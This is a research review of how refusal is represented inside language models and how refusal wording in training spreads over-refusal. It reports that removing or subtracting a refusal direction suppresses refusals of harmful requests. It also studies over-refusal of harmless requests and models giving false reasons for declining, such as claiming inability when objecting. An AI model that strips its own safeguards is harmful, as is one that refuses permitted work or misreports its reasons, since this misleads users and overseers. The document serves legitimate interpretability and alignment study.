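Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for requests to decline and (1, 2) for requests to answer. Then r is (4, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). For a request with activations (4, 3), adding 2r̂ gives (6, 3), removing the direction gives (0, 3), and subtracting 16r̂ gives (−12, 3). Removal sets the number that separates the two sets to zero, while a large subtraction pushes it far below its value for any ordinary request.

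Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied the method to safety refusals in 2024. Itai and colleagues recount that adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and that subtracting or removing it suppressed refusals of harmful ones. A change along the direction is therefore enough to produce a refusal and, at least for the requests tested, refusals depended on it.

Neither result shows what the direction represents. A difference between averages picks up everything that distinguishes the two sets. If all the harmful requests were instructions and all the harmless ones were questions, part of the direction would represent that difference. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, the difference between averages for knowledge abstention also reflected the topics of the questions and how recent their subjects were. A classifier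 trained to separate declined questions from wrongly answered ones relied more on the words that open a refusal.

A large enough push in any direction might also disrupt a model, so researchers need to test random directions. Itai and colleagues did this and found no clear trend in abstention, but they ran that control only once.

### One effect from many directions

Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 categories of request in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six categories concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. The eleventh comes from XSTest. Itai and colleagues point out that none of the categories isolates knowledge abstention.

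In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the safety directions were generally closer to each other than to the other four. Yet adding any of the 11 at full strength had nearly the same effect. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. With a direction added, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the harmful requests and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this shared effect to a single control knob.

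Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything, but they appear at lower strengths. The table gives the range of refusal rates in Gemma for the four non-safety directions and for the other seven.

| Strength (m) | Non-safety directions: harmful / harmless refused (%) | Safety and XSTest directions: harmful / harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89–95 / 20–24 | 93–97 / 21–29 |
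| 30 | 91–96 / 38–40 | 95–99 / 56–82 |
| 60 | 94–100 / 47–71 | 99–100 / 96–100 |

At a strength of 30, all the directions produced similar refusal rates on harmful requests, but the safety directions caused much more over-refusal. Adding the direction for incomplete requests to Qwen-7B left its refusal rates at 50% and 47%, about where they started.

The unmodified models' refusal rates are uncertain. At a strength of 10, Gemma refused fewer than 30% of the harmless requests, although the unmodified model should have refused half. Joad and colleagues also give rates of 44% and 26% for the unmodified Llama, where the design of the test set implies 50% for both. It is therefore safer to compare directions with each other than with the unmodified model. Joad and colleagues' automatic judge can also count a clarifying question as a refusal, as it did when a user asked where to take a friend for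 dinner and the model asked what food the friend liked.

The directions differed most in the reasons they led the model to give. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model with the direction for unsupported requests explained that it was a text-based AI without a body. In Gemma, that direction produced reasons about capability on all 25 harmful requests tested, and the direction for incomplete requests mostly led the model to treat them as unclear. The reasons matched the directions less closely in the other two models, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety reasons. A cross-effect might therefore leave the refusal rate unchanged but give users a wrong explanation.

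Experiments that removed a safety direction suggest that non-safety refusals depend partly on it, to a degree that varies with the model and the requests. When Joad and colleagues removed such a direction from Gemma, the model refused almost no harmful requests in most safety categories but still refused 34 to 45% of requests in the four non-safety categories. They take this as evidence that non-safety refusals have additional components. But Gemma had refused every request in the test before the intervention, so removing the direction also eliminated more than half of the non-safety refusals. On a different set of requests, removing a safety direction changed 96% of Gemma's safety refusals but only 25% of the others. For Qwen-7B the figures were 92% and 76%.

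Joad and colleagues also tested a direction sampled evenly from all 11 categories. In their detailed results, removing it affected 35 to 46% of refusals on average. Elsewhere they report 70 to 87% for this direction, which would suggest a large common core, but the detailed results attribute those figures to directions built in other ways.

### A shared part and a separate reason

Son and colleagues tried to isolate what knowledge abstention and safety refusal have in common by using requests with the same topic and form. They built sets of four requests, two that a model should decline and two that it should answer. Their instructions for generating the requests include this example about finding a phone number.

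| | Request to decline | Matched request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named person living in the user's building | The building's management office |

The final 213 sets covered 20 topics, from personal data to academic cheating. Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six of their models declined both requests on the left and answered both on the right. The six were the original Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, plus a version of each trained first on knowledge abstention and then on safety refusals.

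One direction was computed from the knowledge pairs and another from the safety pairs. At the layer where the two were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. In two newer models, it was 0.78 (Qwen3.5-9B) and 0.72 (Gemma-3-12B). On 125 matched sets derived from XSTest, it was 0.76 for Qwen3.5-9B.

Son and colleagues then split each direction, which has length 1, into a part along the line midway between the two directions and a part perpendicular to that line. The part along the midway line had a length of 0.92 to 0.95. This length gives no information beyond the cosine c between the two directions, because it always equals √((1 + c) / 2). It would be 0.71 even if the directions were perpendicular to each other.

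A test with simple classifiers is more informative. Son and colleagues trained one classifier on the safety pairs to distinguish the unsafe requests from their matches. It was 80 to 86% accurate on the knowledge pairs, about the same as on the safety pairs. A classifier trained on the knowledge pairs was about 95% accurate on those but only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

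They conclude that safety refusal relies more on the shared part, and that knowledge abstention also needs a later step that assesses whether the request is answerable. A simpler explanation may be that many of the knowledge requests contain invented names, which a classifier could learn to spot without learning anything else about declining. Such a classifier would be very accurate on the knowledge pairs but of little use on the safety pairs, which contain no invented names.

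Son and colleagues calculated which words the directions make more likely, to find out what the directions represent. In the trained version of Llama, the shared part made words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely relative to "yes" and "certainly". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "based" and "presently" on the knowledge side from words such as "legal" and "privacy" on the safety side.

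They propose a "commit-then-specify" account of these results, in which a shared component first commits the model to declining and later layers specify whether the reason is a lack of knowledge or an objection. The similarity between the directions peaks a quarter to halfway through the layers, while the part specific to knowledge abstention stands out only near the last layers.

Some behavioural evidence supports the account. Adding either direction at the layer of greatest similarity generally made the trained models decline more of the requests they should have answered, although the effect was weaker in Gemma. But the word lists come from the last layer, so they don't show what the shared part represents where the overlap is greatest. The specific part may also appear late partly because of scale. Son and colleagues measured the specific part without dividing each layer's difference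 by its length, and Itai and colleagues found that these lengths vary greatly between layers. Longer differences in the final layers would make the specific part look larger there, whichever layer served as the reference.

It would also be strange for a model to commit to declining before detecting a reason to. The gap between the two classifiers was present in the early layers, so the model seems to process the two kinds of refusal differently from the start. "Specify" may therefore describe how the model prepares to word its explanation, after separate triggers have led it to decline. That would fit the mechanisms Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where familiar names and dangerous chemicals activated different features.

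Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part among individual features, using sparse autoencoders. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, whose activity best separated refused requests from answered ones. Any two lists had 73 to 98% of their features in common. (They also report that 878 to 893 features appeared on all 11 lists, depending on the layer. This cannot be right, because at each layer some pairs of lists shared fewer than 800.)

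Some shared features seemed to mean different things in different datasets. GPT-4 labelled one feature as requests for publicly harmful communications when given examples from all the datasets together, but as requests for an unsupported format, such as images or audio, when given only examples from CoCoNot. It labelled another feature "Malware and doxxing requests" for crime-related data and "Translate/Transcribe Attached Media" for unsupported requests.

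These labels may depend more on the examples than on the features. GPT-4 saw the 20 requests that activated a feature most strongly in a given dataset, so a feature that responded to any request to produce a document would look specific to harmful requests if the dataset contained only those. Still, if a feature is active on both kinds of request, training on one kind could affect the other, however the feature is labeled. If training on safety refusals strengthens the feature's link to declining, it might also affect how the model responds to requests for unsupported formats.

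### Small overlap, noticeable effects

Of the three studies, only the one by Itai and colleagues directly compares ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety. For each kind, they computed a direction in Qwen3-4B from 64 pairs like those about *Casino Royale*, *Starlight Reverie* and the locked door. They tested the directions on 128 further pairs of each kind, generating each response three times.

At the layers where each direction had the greatest effect, the cosine similarity was 0.19 between knowledge and safety, 0.16 between ambiguity and knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. These values are small, but larger than is typical for two random directions.

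Even so, intervening on either the knowledge direction or the safety direction affected both other kinds of refusal. Intervening on the ambiguity direction affected knowledge abstention but had almost no effect on safety refusals, which is consistent with its lower cosine similarity to the safety direction.

The invented actress mentioned earlier is an example. When asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the unmodified model reasoned that it did not recall such a character. With 16 units of the safety direction subtracted, its reasoning described her as a main character. The question was harmless, so the caution that the safety intervention removed was about a fact the model didn't know.

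This can happen even at a cosine of 0.19. Subtracting 16 units along the safety direction also moves the activations about 3 units (16 × 0.19) along the knowledge direction. Itai and colleagues found that even small interventions along a direction noticeably affected the kind of abstention associated with it, and the smallest they tried were 2 and 4 units, so a 3-unit side effect could matter. The calculation is approximate because the two directions come from slightly different layers.

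*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) shows that intervening on one refusal direction can affect another even when the two are exactly perpendicular. Later layers transform and combine activations, so signals that are separate at one layer may feed into the same computation later. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test of independence that accounts for these effects, and still found several independent directions for safety refusal alone.

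### Why the measurements disagree

The table lists the overlap each study found between safety refusal and either another kind of non-compliance or the recognition of a reason not to comply.

| Study | Compared with safety refusal | Model | Layer | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Knowledge abstention | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of all layers | 0.05 |
| Aaliyan | Knowledge abstention | Gemma-2-9B | Most relevant to safety | 0.12 |
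| Du and Hu | Recognising impossible requests | 11 models | Same layer for both | 0.09 |
| Itai and colleagues | Knowledge abstention | Qwen3-4B | Most effective for each | 0.19 |
| Joad and colleagues | Capability refusal | Gemma-2-9B | One chosen layer | 0.30 or 0.69 |
| Son and colleagues | Knowledge abstention | Gemma-2-9B | Greatest overlap | 0.71 |
| Son and colleagues | Knowledge abstention | Llama-3-8B | Greatest overlap | 0.79 |

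Model size cannot explain the disagreement, because the values for Gemma-2-9B alone range from 0.12 to 0.71. The choice of layer explains only a little of it. Son and colleagues report the layer with the greatest overlap, which favours a high figure, but the highest value at any layer in Aaliyan's Llama model was 0.18.

Results can also depend on where in the text researchers measure, as Zhao and colleagues found when they compared the end of the instruction with the end of the full prompt. But Son, Itai and Joad all took their main measurements at or near the end of the prompt, so position probably doesn't explain why their results differ.

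The choice of requests probably matters most. Joad and colleagues compared nearly all their categories with the same pool of harmless requests, which by itself makes the refusal directions overlap. Suppose that safety requests, unsupported requests and harmless requests form three otherwise unrelated groups in the model's activations, and that the averages of the groups form an equilateral triangle. Both refusal directions start from the harmless corner, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and the cosine is 0.5. The typical values of 0.4 to 0.6 therefore need not reflect anything the refusals have in common.

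The cosine between two directions also depends on the source of the requests. The direction for CoCoNot's unsupported requests had a cosine of 0.69 with the direction for CoCoNot's safety requests, but only 0.30 with a safety direction from another dataset, WildGuardMix. The harmless requests also came from WildGuardMix, so anything distinctive about how CoCoNot's requests were written would have become part of both CoCoNot directions and raised their cosine.

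Dataset style is only part of the explanation, however. The direction for CoCoNot's safety requests was even closer to the one for crime-related requests from SORRY-Bench, at 0.89. Joad and colleagues also found that every category spans many topics. They then rewrote requests to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, and recomputed the direction. When they turned safety requests into capability requests, adding the new direction to Gemma raised the number of capability reasons from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two similar rewrites of safety requests had no such effect. Three rewrites that turned other requests into safety requests raised the number of safety reasons by only 4 to 7, which could be due to chance.

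Son and colleagues matched each kind of refusal with its own answerable requests, but the two answerable sets may have been similar enough to act as a common baseline. In the phone number example, both requests to decline concern an individual and both requests to answer concern an organisation. The instructions for writing the answerable requests recommend public institutions for both kinds. Part of the shared direction may therefore represent the difference between people and institutions. When Son and colleagues checked whether shared templates explained the similarity, they found that the activations for the two sets of answerable requests were slightly more alike than those for the two sets of refused ones, which a common baseline would also produce. A common baseline probably doesn't explain the whole overlap, since 0.70 to 0.79 is well above 0.5 and the shared part favoured words of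 apology.

Itai and colleagues matched the requests within each kind of refusal but not between kinds. Their knowledge pairs are trivia questions, while their safety pairs are instructions that swap a harmful task for an ordinary one, such as planning meals. The two directions therefore have no set of requests in common, and the safety direction may also reflect some of the difference in topic between locks and meals. Both problems would tend to keep the cosine low.

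The comparison also depends on how the models responded to the requests. Son and colleagues compared requests that the models had declined with requests they had answered, so any internal activity involved in declining should appear in both of their directions. Itai and colleagues sorted requests by what the model should do, whether or not it did so. Du and Hu studied impossible requests, which the models hardly ever met with a standard refusal, so their direction mostly captures recognition that something is wrong with the request. Their safety direction still distinguished impossible from solvable maths requests with an average score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, which they attribute to shared topic and format.

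Both the low and the high cosines may therefore be correct. Separate triggers would produce the low ones, and a shared act of declining would produce part of the high ones. To test this, researchers could split Son and colleagues' candidate requests by whether a model declined them and recompute the directions for each group. If the shared part is the act of declining, the overlap should be lower for requests that the model should have declined but answered.

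The type of intervention explains much of the remaining disagreement. Removing one behaviour's direction barely affects another behaviour when the cosine between their directions is as low as in Aaliyan's test. A large addition can make a model refuse every request, as happened in Gemma, and a large subtraction can make it refuse none. Son and colleagues only added directions, so they could not test whether knowledge abstention depends on the safety direction. Itai and colleagues both added and subtracted, but their unmodified model's safety refusal rate was already 100%, so an intervention could only lower it.

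### What a shared component means for training

If different kinds of refusal share an internal component, training on one kind can affect another. Safety refusal examples that strengthen the component may also make the model decline factual questions more readily. Son and colleagues' training results partly fit this, since safety training affected knowledge abstention more consistently than abstention training affected safety refusals. The classifiers showed a similar imbalance. But a classifier reads a model's activations without changing them, so it cannot show which connections training will strengthen.

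A shared component also does not show that a pooled signal caused a cross-effect, since a typed reward could strengthen the same component. The component might also have existed before any refusal training. Son and colleagues measured the overlap in chat models, which developers had already trained to decline, often by undisclosed methods. They did not measure it in models that had only been pretrained.

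After their fine-tuning on knowledge abstention and then on safety refusals, the highest cosine similarity between the directions fell slightly in all three models, from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama and Qwen and from 0.71 to 0.70 in Gemma. Each dataset had its own target responses, so this is weak evidence of what a pooled reward would do, but it shows that a model can learn more of both behaviours without its directions merging.

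Son and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using one training objective for refusal in general and others for particular reasons, with extra work on uncertainty for knowledge abstention. The shared component could make these objectives harder to tune, because training aimed at one reason for refusing may also affect refusals for other reasons.

The experiment with pooled and typed rewards described earlier could reveal more if researchers also measured the directions in every copy before and after training. They would need the same matched requests and the same layer each time, because the cosine between directions in a single model can vary from 0.12 to 0.71 depending on those choices. If pooling couples the behaviours, the cosine should rise more in the pooled copy than in the typed one. If over-abstention rises equally in both copies and the cosine stays the same, the likely cause is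 a component that existed before this training.

Such measurements would also have to distinguish a shared decision from shared wording. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the direction for knowledge abstention mainly represented the opening words of a refusal, rather than general knowledge of what the model knows. Safety refusals often begin with the same apology. A model trained to open its safety refusals and its "I don't know" responses differently might therefore show less overlap between them in its last layers, even if the decision to decline still depended on the same component in earlier layers.

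## Whether stock refusal phrases spread refusals and hide the reason

Safety refusals and "I don't know" responses often open with the same apology, and this shared wording may link them more strongly than the shared category of "refusal" does. Supervised fine-tuning works word by word, so a model gets more training on an opening that recurs in hundreds of examples than on the explanations that follow. It could learn to respond to a few alarming words with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", whatever else the request contains. If so, a developer could keep a single category for everything the model should decline and still avoid much of the damage by rewriting the responses.

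### Separating the phrase from the explanation

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim tested the effect of refusal wording. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. The harmful requests came from a publicly available safety dataset in which nearly nine in ten responses combine a refusal phrase with an explanation.

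A larger model rewrote the refusals, while the requests stayed the same. One version kept both the stock refusal phrase and the explanation, another kept only the phrase, and a third kept only the explanation. For a request about making counterfeit money, the explanation alone was that counterfeiting is illegal and can bring severe penalties. This withholds help without stating a refusal. In a fourth version the explanation named counterfeiting, and in a fifth it referred only to "this kind of behavior".

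The table shows how many of XSTest's harmless requests each model carried out. The last column gives the range across the four models on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. For the harmless requests, a judge model counted partial refusals and evasive warnings as refusals.

| Safety responses in training | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Gemma-2-9B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Harmful requests carried out (%) |
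|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase and explanation | 39 | 49 | 44 | 37 | 0–3 |
| Phrase alone | 48 | 56 | 50 | 31 | 0–5 |
| Explanation alone | 71 | 75 | 68 | 65 | 0–6 |
| Explanation in general terms | 66 | 69 | 60 | 60 | 1–5 |
| Explanation naming the request | 80 | 83 | 72 | 72 | 2–8 |

In Llama, dropping the stock phrase raised compliance with harmless requests from 39% to 71%, and naming the request raised it to 80%. Compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench stayed between 2% and 4%. Every version trained the model to decline the same 256 requests, so these differences come from the wording rather than the category. Length does not explain them either. When Kim and Kim cut each explanation to its first sentence, about the length of the stock phrase, the four models still complied with 69% to 74% of the harmless requests.

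The position of the phrase mattered too. Llama complied with 39% of the harmless requests with the phrase at the start of the response, 58% with it in the middle, and 60% with it at the end. An opening apology commits the model to refusing before it has written anything about the request. Kim and Kim measured Llama's uncertainty about its first word using entropy, which is 0 when one word is certain. On XSTest's harmless requests, the entropy was 0.25 after training with the phrase and explanation, and 0.84 after training with the explanation alone.

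A stock opening can have this effect even if it isn't a refusal. When the researchers began the explanations with "Thank you for asking!", compliance with harmless requests fell from 65–75% to 44–55%. Asked how to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained this way thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while a model trained on explanations alone described how to apply epoxy putty. The models had probably learned to associate the greeting with the safety examples. Varying the refusal phrase helped less than dropping it. With 15 handwritten phrases in different styles, compliance with harmless requests rose by 6 to 16 points in three models and not at all in Gemma. Mistral also complied with 10% of AdvBench's harmful requests, up from 1%.

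Repetition therefore seems to cause much of the harm, whatever the repeated words mean. If a developer gave each kind of non-compliance its own fixed sentence, safety refusals and "I don't know" would no longer share an opening, but each sentence could still spread to requests that resemble its own training examples.

Dropping the phrase slightly reduced safety. Compliance with MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral, although with GPT-5.1 as the judge, the higher figures were only 2% and 0%. On four further safety benchmarks, which include jailbreaks, models trained on explanations alone complied with an average of 13 to 20% of requests, compared with 14 to 21% for models trained on both the phrase and the explanation. Average scores on six general tests changed by little more than a point, though Qwen's score on school maths problems fell from 76% to 69%.

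The stock phrase led to more refusals of harmless requests as safety data increased. When Kim and Kim raised the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048, Llama's compliance with harmless requests fell from 48% to 16% after training on the phrase alone, but only from 71% to 70% after training on the explanation alone. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama had the same problem, complying with 50% after training on the phrase and explanation together and 75% after training on the explanation alone.

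The experiment had no copy trained without safety examples, so it cannot show how many of the remaining refusals are due to the category. Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 85% of the harmless requests and 7% of AdvBench. A developer's full training process can evidently produce less over-refusal than any of these small datasets did, but Meta has not disclosed enough about its data to determine whether wording was the reason.

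### How harmless words come to trigger a refusal

To test what models learn to associate with the refusal phrase, Kim and Kim chose five words that are common in harmful requests: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained five versions of each model, one per word, on the same 256 harmful requests, with an explanation in every response. For each version, they added the refusal phrase only to the responses to requests containing that version's word, about 51 in all. They then tested each version on 50 harmless requests for each of the five words.

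If the model learns to link the refusal phrase to particular words, the version trained with the phrase on "shoot" requests should refuse more harmless questions, such as where to shoot a good photo. Llama's compliance with harmless "shoot" requests fell from 88% to 72%. The table averages the published results over the five words and compares each version with a model trained on explanations alone.

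| Model | Fall in compliance for the chosen word (points) | Average fall for the other four words (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.6 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8 | 6.8 |

The phrase most affected the word it was attached to, but it also affected the others somewhat, especially in Gemma and Qwen. The clearest case was harmless "money" requests. In Llama, compliance with them fell from 60% to 42% when the phrase was attached to any of the other four words. Attaching it to "money" itself lowered compliance to 36%, only three fewer requests out of 50. Kim and Kim describe the results for other words as comparable to those without the phrase, which fits most of Llama's results but not Gemma's.

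*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks in the training data for "refusal triggers", its term for the harmless parts of harmful requests. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the cues "create a video" and "Can you help me". Fine-tuning a model to refuse this request can link these cues, as well as the harmful intent, to refusal.

The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a cabinet legally and securely. They tested a version of Llama 3 that other developers had modified to refuse very little. It refused about 4% of the cleaned-up requests before fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone. Even when ordinary instructions made up 80% of the weight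 in training, it refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% for looser rewrites that left out some of the original details, so refusals became less common as the requests grew less similar to the training data.

The refusals also spread to requests that had little in common with the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca as the harmless part of the data, the model refused 96% of school maths problems and 99% of requests about databases, up from less than 1% of each. When they replaced the Alpaca data with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers, those rates were 1% and 5%. The share of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests that got past the model rose from 1% to 8%, a larger loss of safety than Kim and Kim found from dropping the phrase.

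Reinforcement learning produced a different pattern. The reward came from a rule that checked whether the response was harmful, so the model had no target phrase to copy. With the same Alpaca data, it refused none of the maths problems and 2% of the database requests, but 98% of OR-Bench's hard safe prompts. One would expect this if copied wording spreads refusals to unrelated requests, while the category alone affects requests that look harmful. However, the method also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour, and that penalty alone could explain the result.

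Xue and colleagues varied the harmless examples and the training method, but never the refusal phrase. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that harmless cues trigger refusals than that stock wording does. They also detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. A model trained on explanations alone would often decline without those phrases, and this method would count those refusals as compliance.

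### From safety refusals to other kinds of non-compliance

Both studies trained models on safety refusals and ordinary instructions. Neither trained them on "I don't know" responses or clarification requests, or tested whether the model abstained when it lacked the facts to answer. So we can only infer that a shared phrase would spread declining from one kind of non-compliance to another.

The idea that stock refusal phrases spread refusals has some support. A cue such as "Can you help me" can open a question about an obscure film as easily as a request for a fake testimonial. If the cue becomes linked to a stock refusal, the model might decline both. The refused maths problems show that refusals can spread to questions a model is able to answer. But the keyword experiment suggests that a phrase mostly affects prompts with cues like those it was trained with, and questions about films share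 few cues with requests about weapons.

Refusals can also spread when they include explanations. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, each refusal explained the problem with the date in the question, yet the model began to decline unrelated quiz questions. Explanations may work better for safety refusals because the harm they describe is absent from harmless requests that look similar. An explanation that an event is too recent helps the model less if it cannot reliably tell which events are recent.

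Kim and Kim's examples hint that safety training can spread to capability refusals. When asked for the best way to fix a cracked pipe, a model trained with the phrase and explanation apologised that, as an AI language model, it had no physical capabilities to fix pipes. The user had asked only for instructions, which the model could have written. Another model, asked how to shoot a goal in football, gave a similar excuse before offering some tips. The models may have picked up this excuse from chatbot text in their pretraining data, where it may usually have followed an apology. Kim and Kim don't report how often the excuse occurred, so these examples show only that safety training can leave a model giving the wrong reason for declining.

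### The reasons that models give

The taxonomy of Li and colleagues has three layers. The first records whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all. Coders judge this by what the response delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer, or do the reverse. For responses that do not comply, the second layer records one of four stated reasons, and the third records features of the wording, such as apologies, criticism of the request and offers of other help.

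| Stated reason | Typical wording | Share of refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The request would cause harm or is illegal | 70 |
| None | "I can't help with that." | 23 |
| Policy | The model's guidelines do not allow it | 6 |
| Capacity | The model lacks the information, access or feelings needed | 1 |

The shares come from 16 models, each given 200 harmful requests. GPT-5.5 coded the responses and matched human coders on the stated reason in 72 of 77 test cases. The models declined 77% of the time, or about 2,460 times, so only around 25 refusals claimed a lack of capacity. So models rarely pretend to be unable to help when a request is plainly harmful.

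Older models gave reasons less often. GPT-4o gave none in 92% of its refusals, and the two Llama 3.1 models gave none in 68% and 77%. Claude Opus 4.6 cited ethics in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologized in more than 90% of refusals in early 2024, but in at most 4% in early 2026. The opening that Kim and Kim studied may therefore matter less in these companies' newest models, although a different fixed opening could have the same effect.

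All the requests in this study were harmful, so it could not detect a model citing ethics when it merely lacked the knowledge, or falsely claiming inability on a harmless request like the one about the pipe. The capacity category combines missing tools, missing knowledge and the lack of a body or emotions, so researchers would have to divide it to separate capability refusals from knowledge abstention.

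The coding rules also count "I can't help with that" as giving no reason, even though "can't" literally refers to ability. This is sensible for requests about weapons, where few readers would take the word literally. But when a user asks the model to read a file or find a recent event, "can't" could mean either that the model is unable to or that it is refusing, and the user has to guess which.

### When "I can't" stands for "I won't"

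Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how to get through a tenant's locked door. The model objects, but it replies that it has no information about that type of lock. The landlord might then try to supply the missing information by describing the lock or uploading its manual. This wastes time if the model keeps objecting, and it is a safety failure if the model ends up helping. A tenant locked out of her own flat might get the same reply and give up, although explaining her situation could have changed the model's decision.

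The opposite mistake can lead users to trust a model too much. If it answers "Who wrote *Starlight Reverie*?" with "I'm not allowed to discuss that", the user may conclude that the novel exists and that the model knows its author. The user might then try a less restricted model, which could invent a name. Li and colleagues studied only the models' responses, so they did not test how users react to either mistake.

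A false reason for refusing can also change what an agent is able to do. If an agent declines to delete customer records because it judges the deletion improper, but reports that it lacks access, an administrator may grant it access. The next version of the agent, or a different agent using the same account, might not object to the deletion.

Misreported reasons also make refusal records less reliable for building a signal that distinguishes types of refusal. Suppose a company logs 1,000 refusals, of which 900 were objections and 100 were due to missing tools or knowledge. If the model gives the correct one of these two reasons 90% of the time in each group, it will label 90 objections and 90 of the other refusals "cannot". Half of the refusals with that label would then be objections.

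The company might later add a search tool and delete the "cannot" refusals from its training data, assuming the model can now answer those requests. That would also delete 90 safety refusals. Refusals without a reason are no better as labels. If a model resembled GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' tests, more than nine in ten of its safety refusals would include no usable reason.

A developer could label refusals more accurately by supplying the missing fact or tool and asking again. If the model still declines, its claim of inability was probably false or incomplete. This takes more work than reading the logs and needs care, because the added material might make the request look more or less harmful.

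### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The two companies' published rules cover different parts of this problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covers inability in its rules on following instructions. A model that can't carry out an instruction should say so explicitly and follow the rest, or refuse if it can't proceed. The rules make an exception for confidential information, such as a developer's private instructions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would include a question about an invented novel.

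OpenAI's Model Spec puts objections in their own section, "Stay in bounds", which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as covering all the reasons OpenAI wants its models to refuse. The spec therefore separates objections from other reasons for declining to some extent, though it also uses "refuse" for tasks the model can't do. In September 2025, OpenAI changed its recommended style for safety refusals to "safe completion", in which the model gives what help it safely can. OpenAI expected this to make responses more transparent about where the safety limits lie.

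OpenAI also promises that people will be able to learn the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour, but it does this mainly by publishing the document. The promise applies to its own products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require developers who build on its models to do the same, so a user of another company's app may never learn why a model declined.

*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's guidance on how its Claude models should refuse. Claude does not have to give its reasons for declining all or part of a task, but it should make clear that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". If it does help, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It should not deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it can do no better.

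Under this rule, the model can tell the landlord "I won't help with that", with or without a reason. "I have no information about that lock" would be hard to defend if the model did have the information, since it also implies that the model can do no better. The rule against disguised poor answers also applies to partial help. If a safe completion left out the dangerous steps without saying so, the user could think the answer was complete.

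Both sets of rules are goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully follow its own. A model could follow Anthropic's rule perfectly and still never give a reason for refusing. That would be honest towards users, but the refusals in the company's logs would not be labelled by reason. A developer who wanted both honest replies and labelled logs could have the model record a reason code separately from its reply, much as RefusalBench requires, and check a sample of the codes by supplying the missing fact or tool and asking again.

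## What human raters and model judges reward in each kind of refusal

The worked example of a shared weight used invented preferences, in which judges favoured declining 95% of the time on harmful requests and 20% of the time on factual questions. The real gap may be smaller or reversed. Real preferences also come from people with different aims. Chatbot users vote for the response they like better, while paid raters follow a developer's instructions, which may be to prefer the safer response. Raters may therefore favour a refusal that annoys users, and either judgement can become a training label.

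### Refusals in public training data

Von Recum and colleagues collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets to study the reasons behind them. GPT-4o proposed categories from their taxonomy, and one of eight annotators checked each proposal. More than half of the refusals came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and most of the rest came from datasets of instructions paired with responses. A model could learn to imitate these refusals in fine-tuning, but the data don't show which of two responses a rater preferred.

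The collection contains both "cannot" and "should not" refusals, but their proportions don't reliably show how common each kind is in training data generally. The researchers searched for responses similar to refusals they had already found, which favours common types, and the makers of some public datasets had filtered refusals out.

Four annotators then labelled 501 of the refusals independently. All four agreed on a single category in 27% of cases, while in 10% they used four or more categories between them. Krippendorff's alpha between each annotator and the majority ranged from 0.50 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers had chosen the 501 for variety, so agreement on typical refusals is probably higher. Much of the disagreement arose because the model had given no reason, so the annotators had to infer one from the request.

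Most of the confusions that von Recum and colleagues describe are between two kinds of "cannot" refusal or two kinds of "should not" refusal. Annotators mixed up facts missing from the training data with facts that postdate it, and they often labelled offensive content as hazardous information as well. Labelling refusals only as "cannot" or "should not" would therefore probably be more reliable than using the full set of categories. Refusals labelled as missing context seldom received another label, so clarification requests may be among the easier kinds to label.

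A small classifier labelled refusals for roughly half a cent per thousand and matched the annotators' majority label 52% of the time, about as often as the best language model tested. A developer could sort a very large dataset this way, but if nearly half the detailed labels were wrong, a signal meant to distinguish the reasons for refusing would still mix many of them.

### What chatbot users vote for

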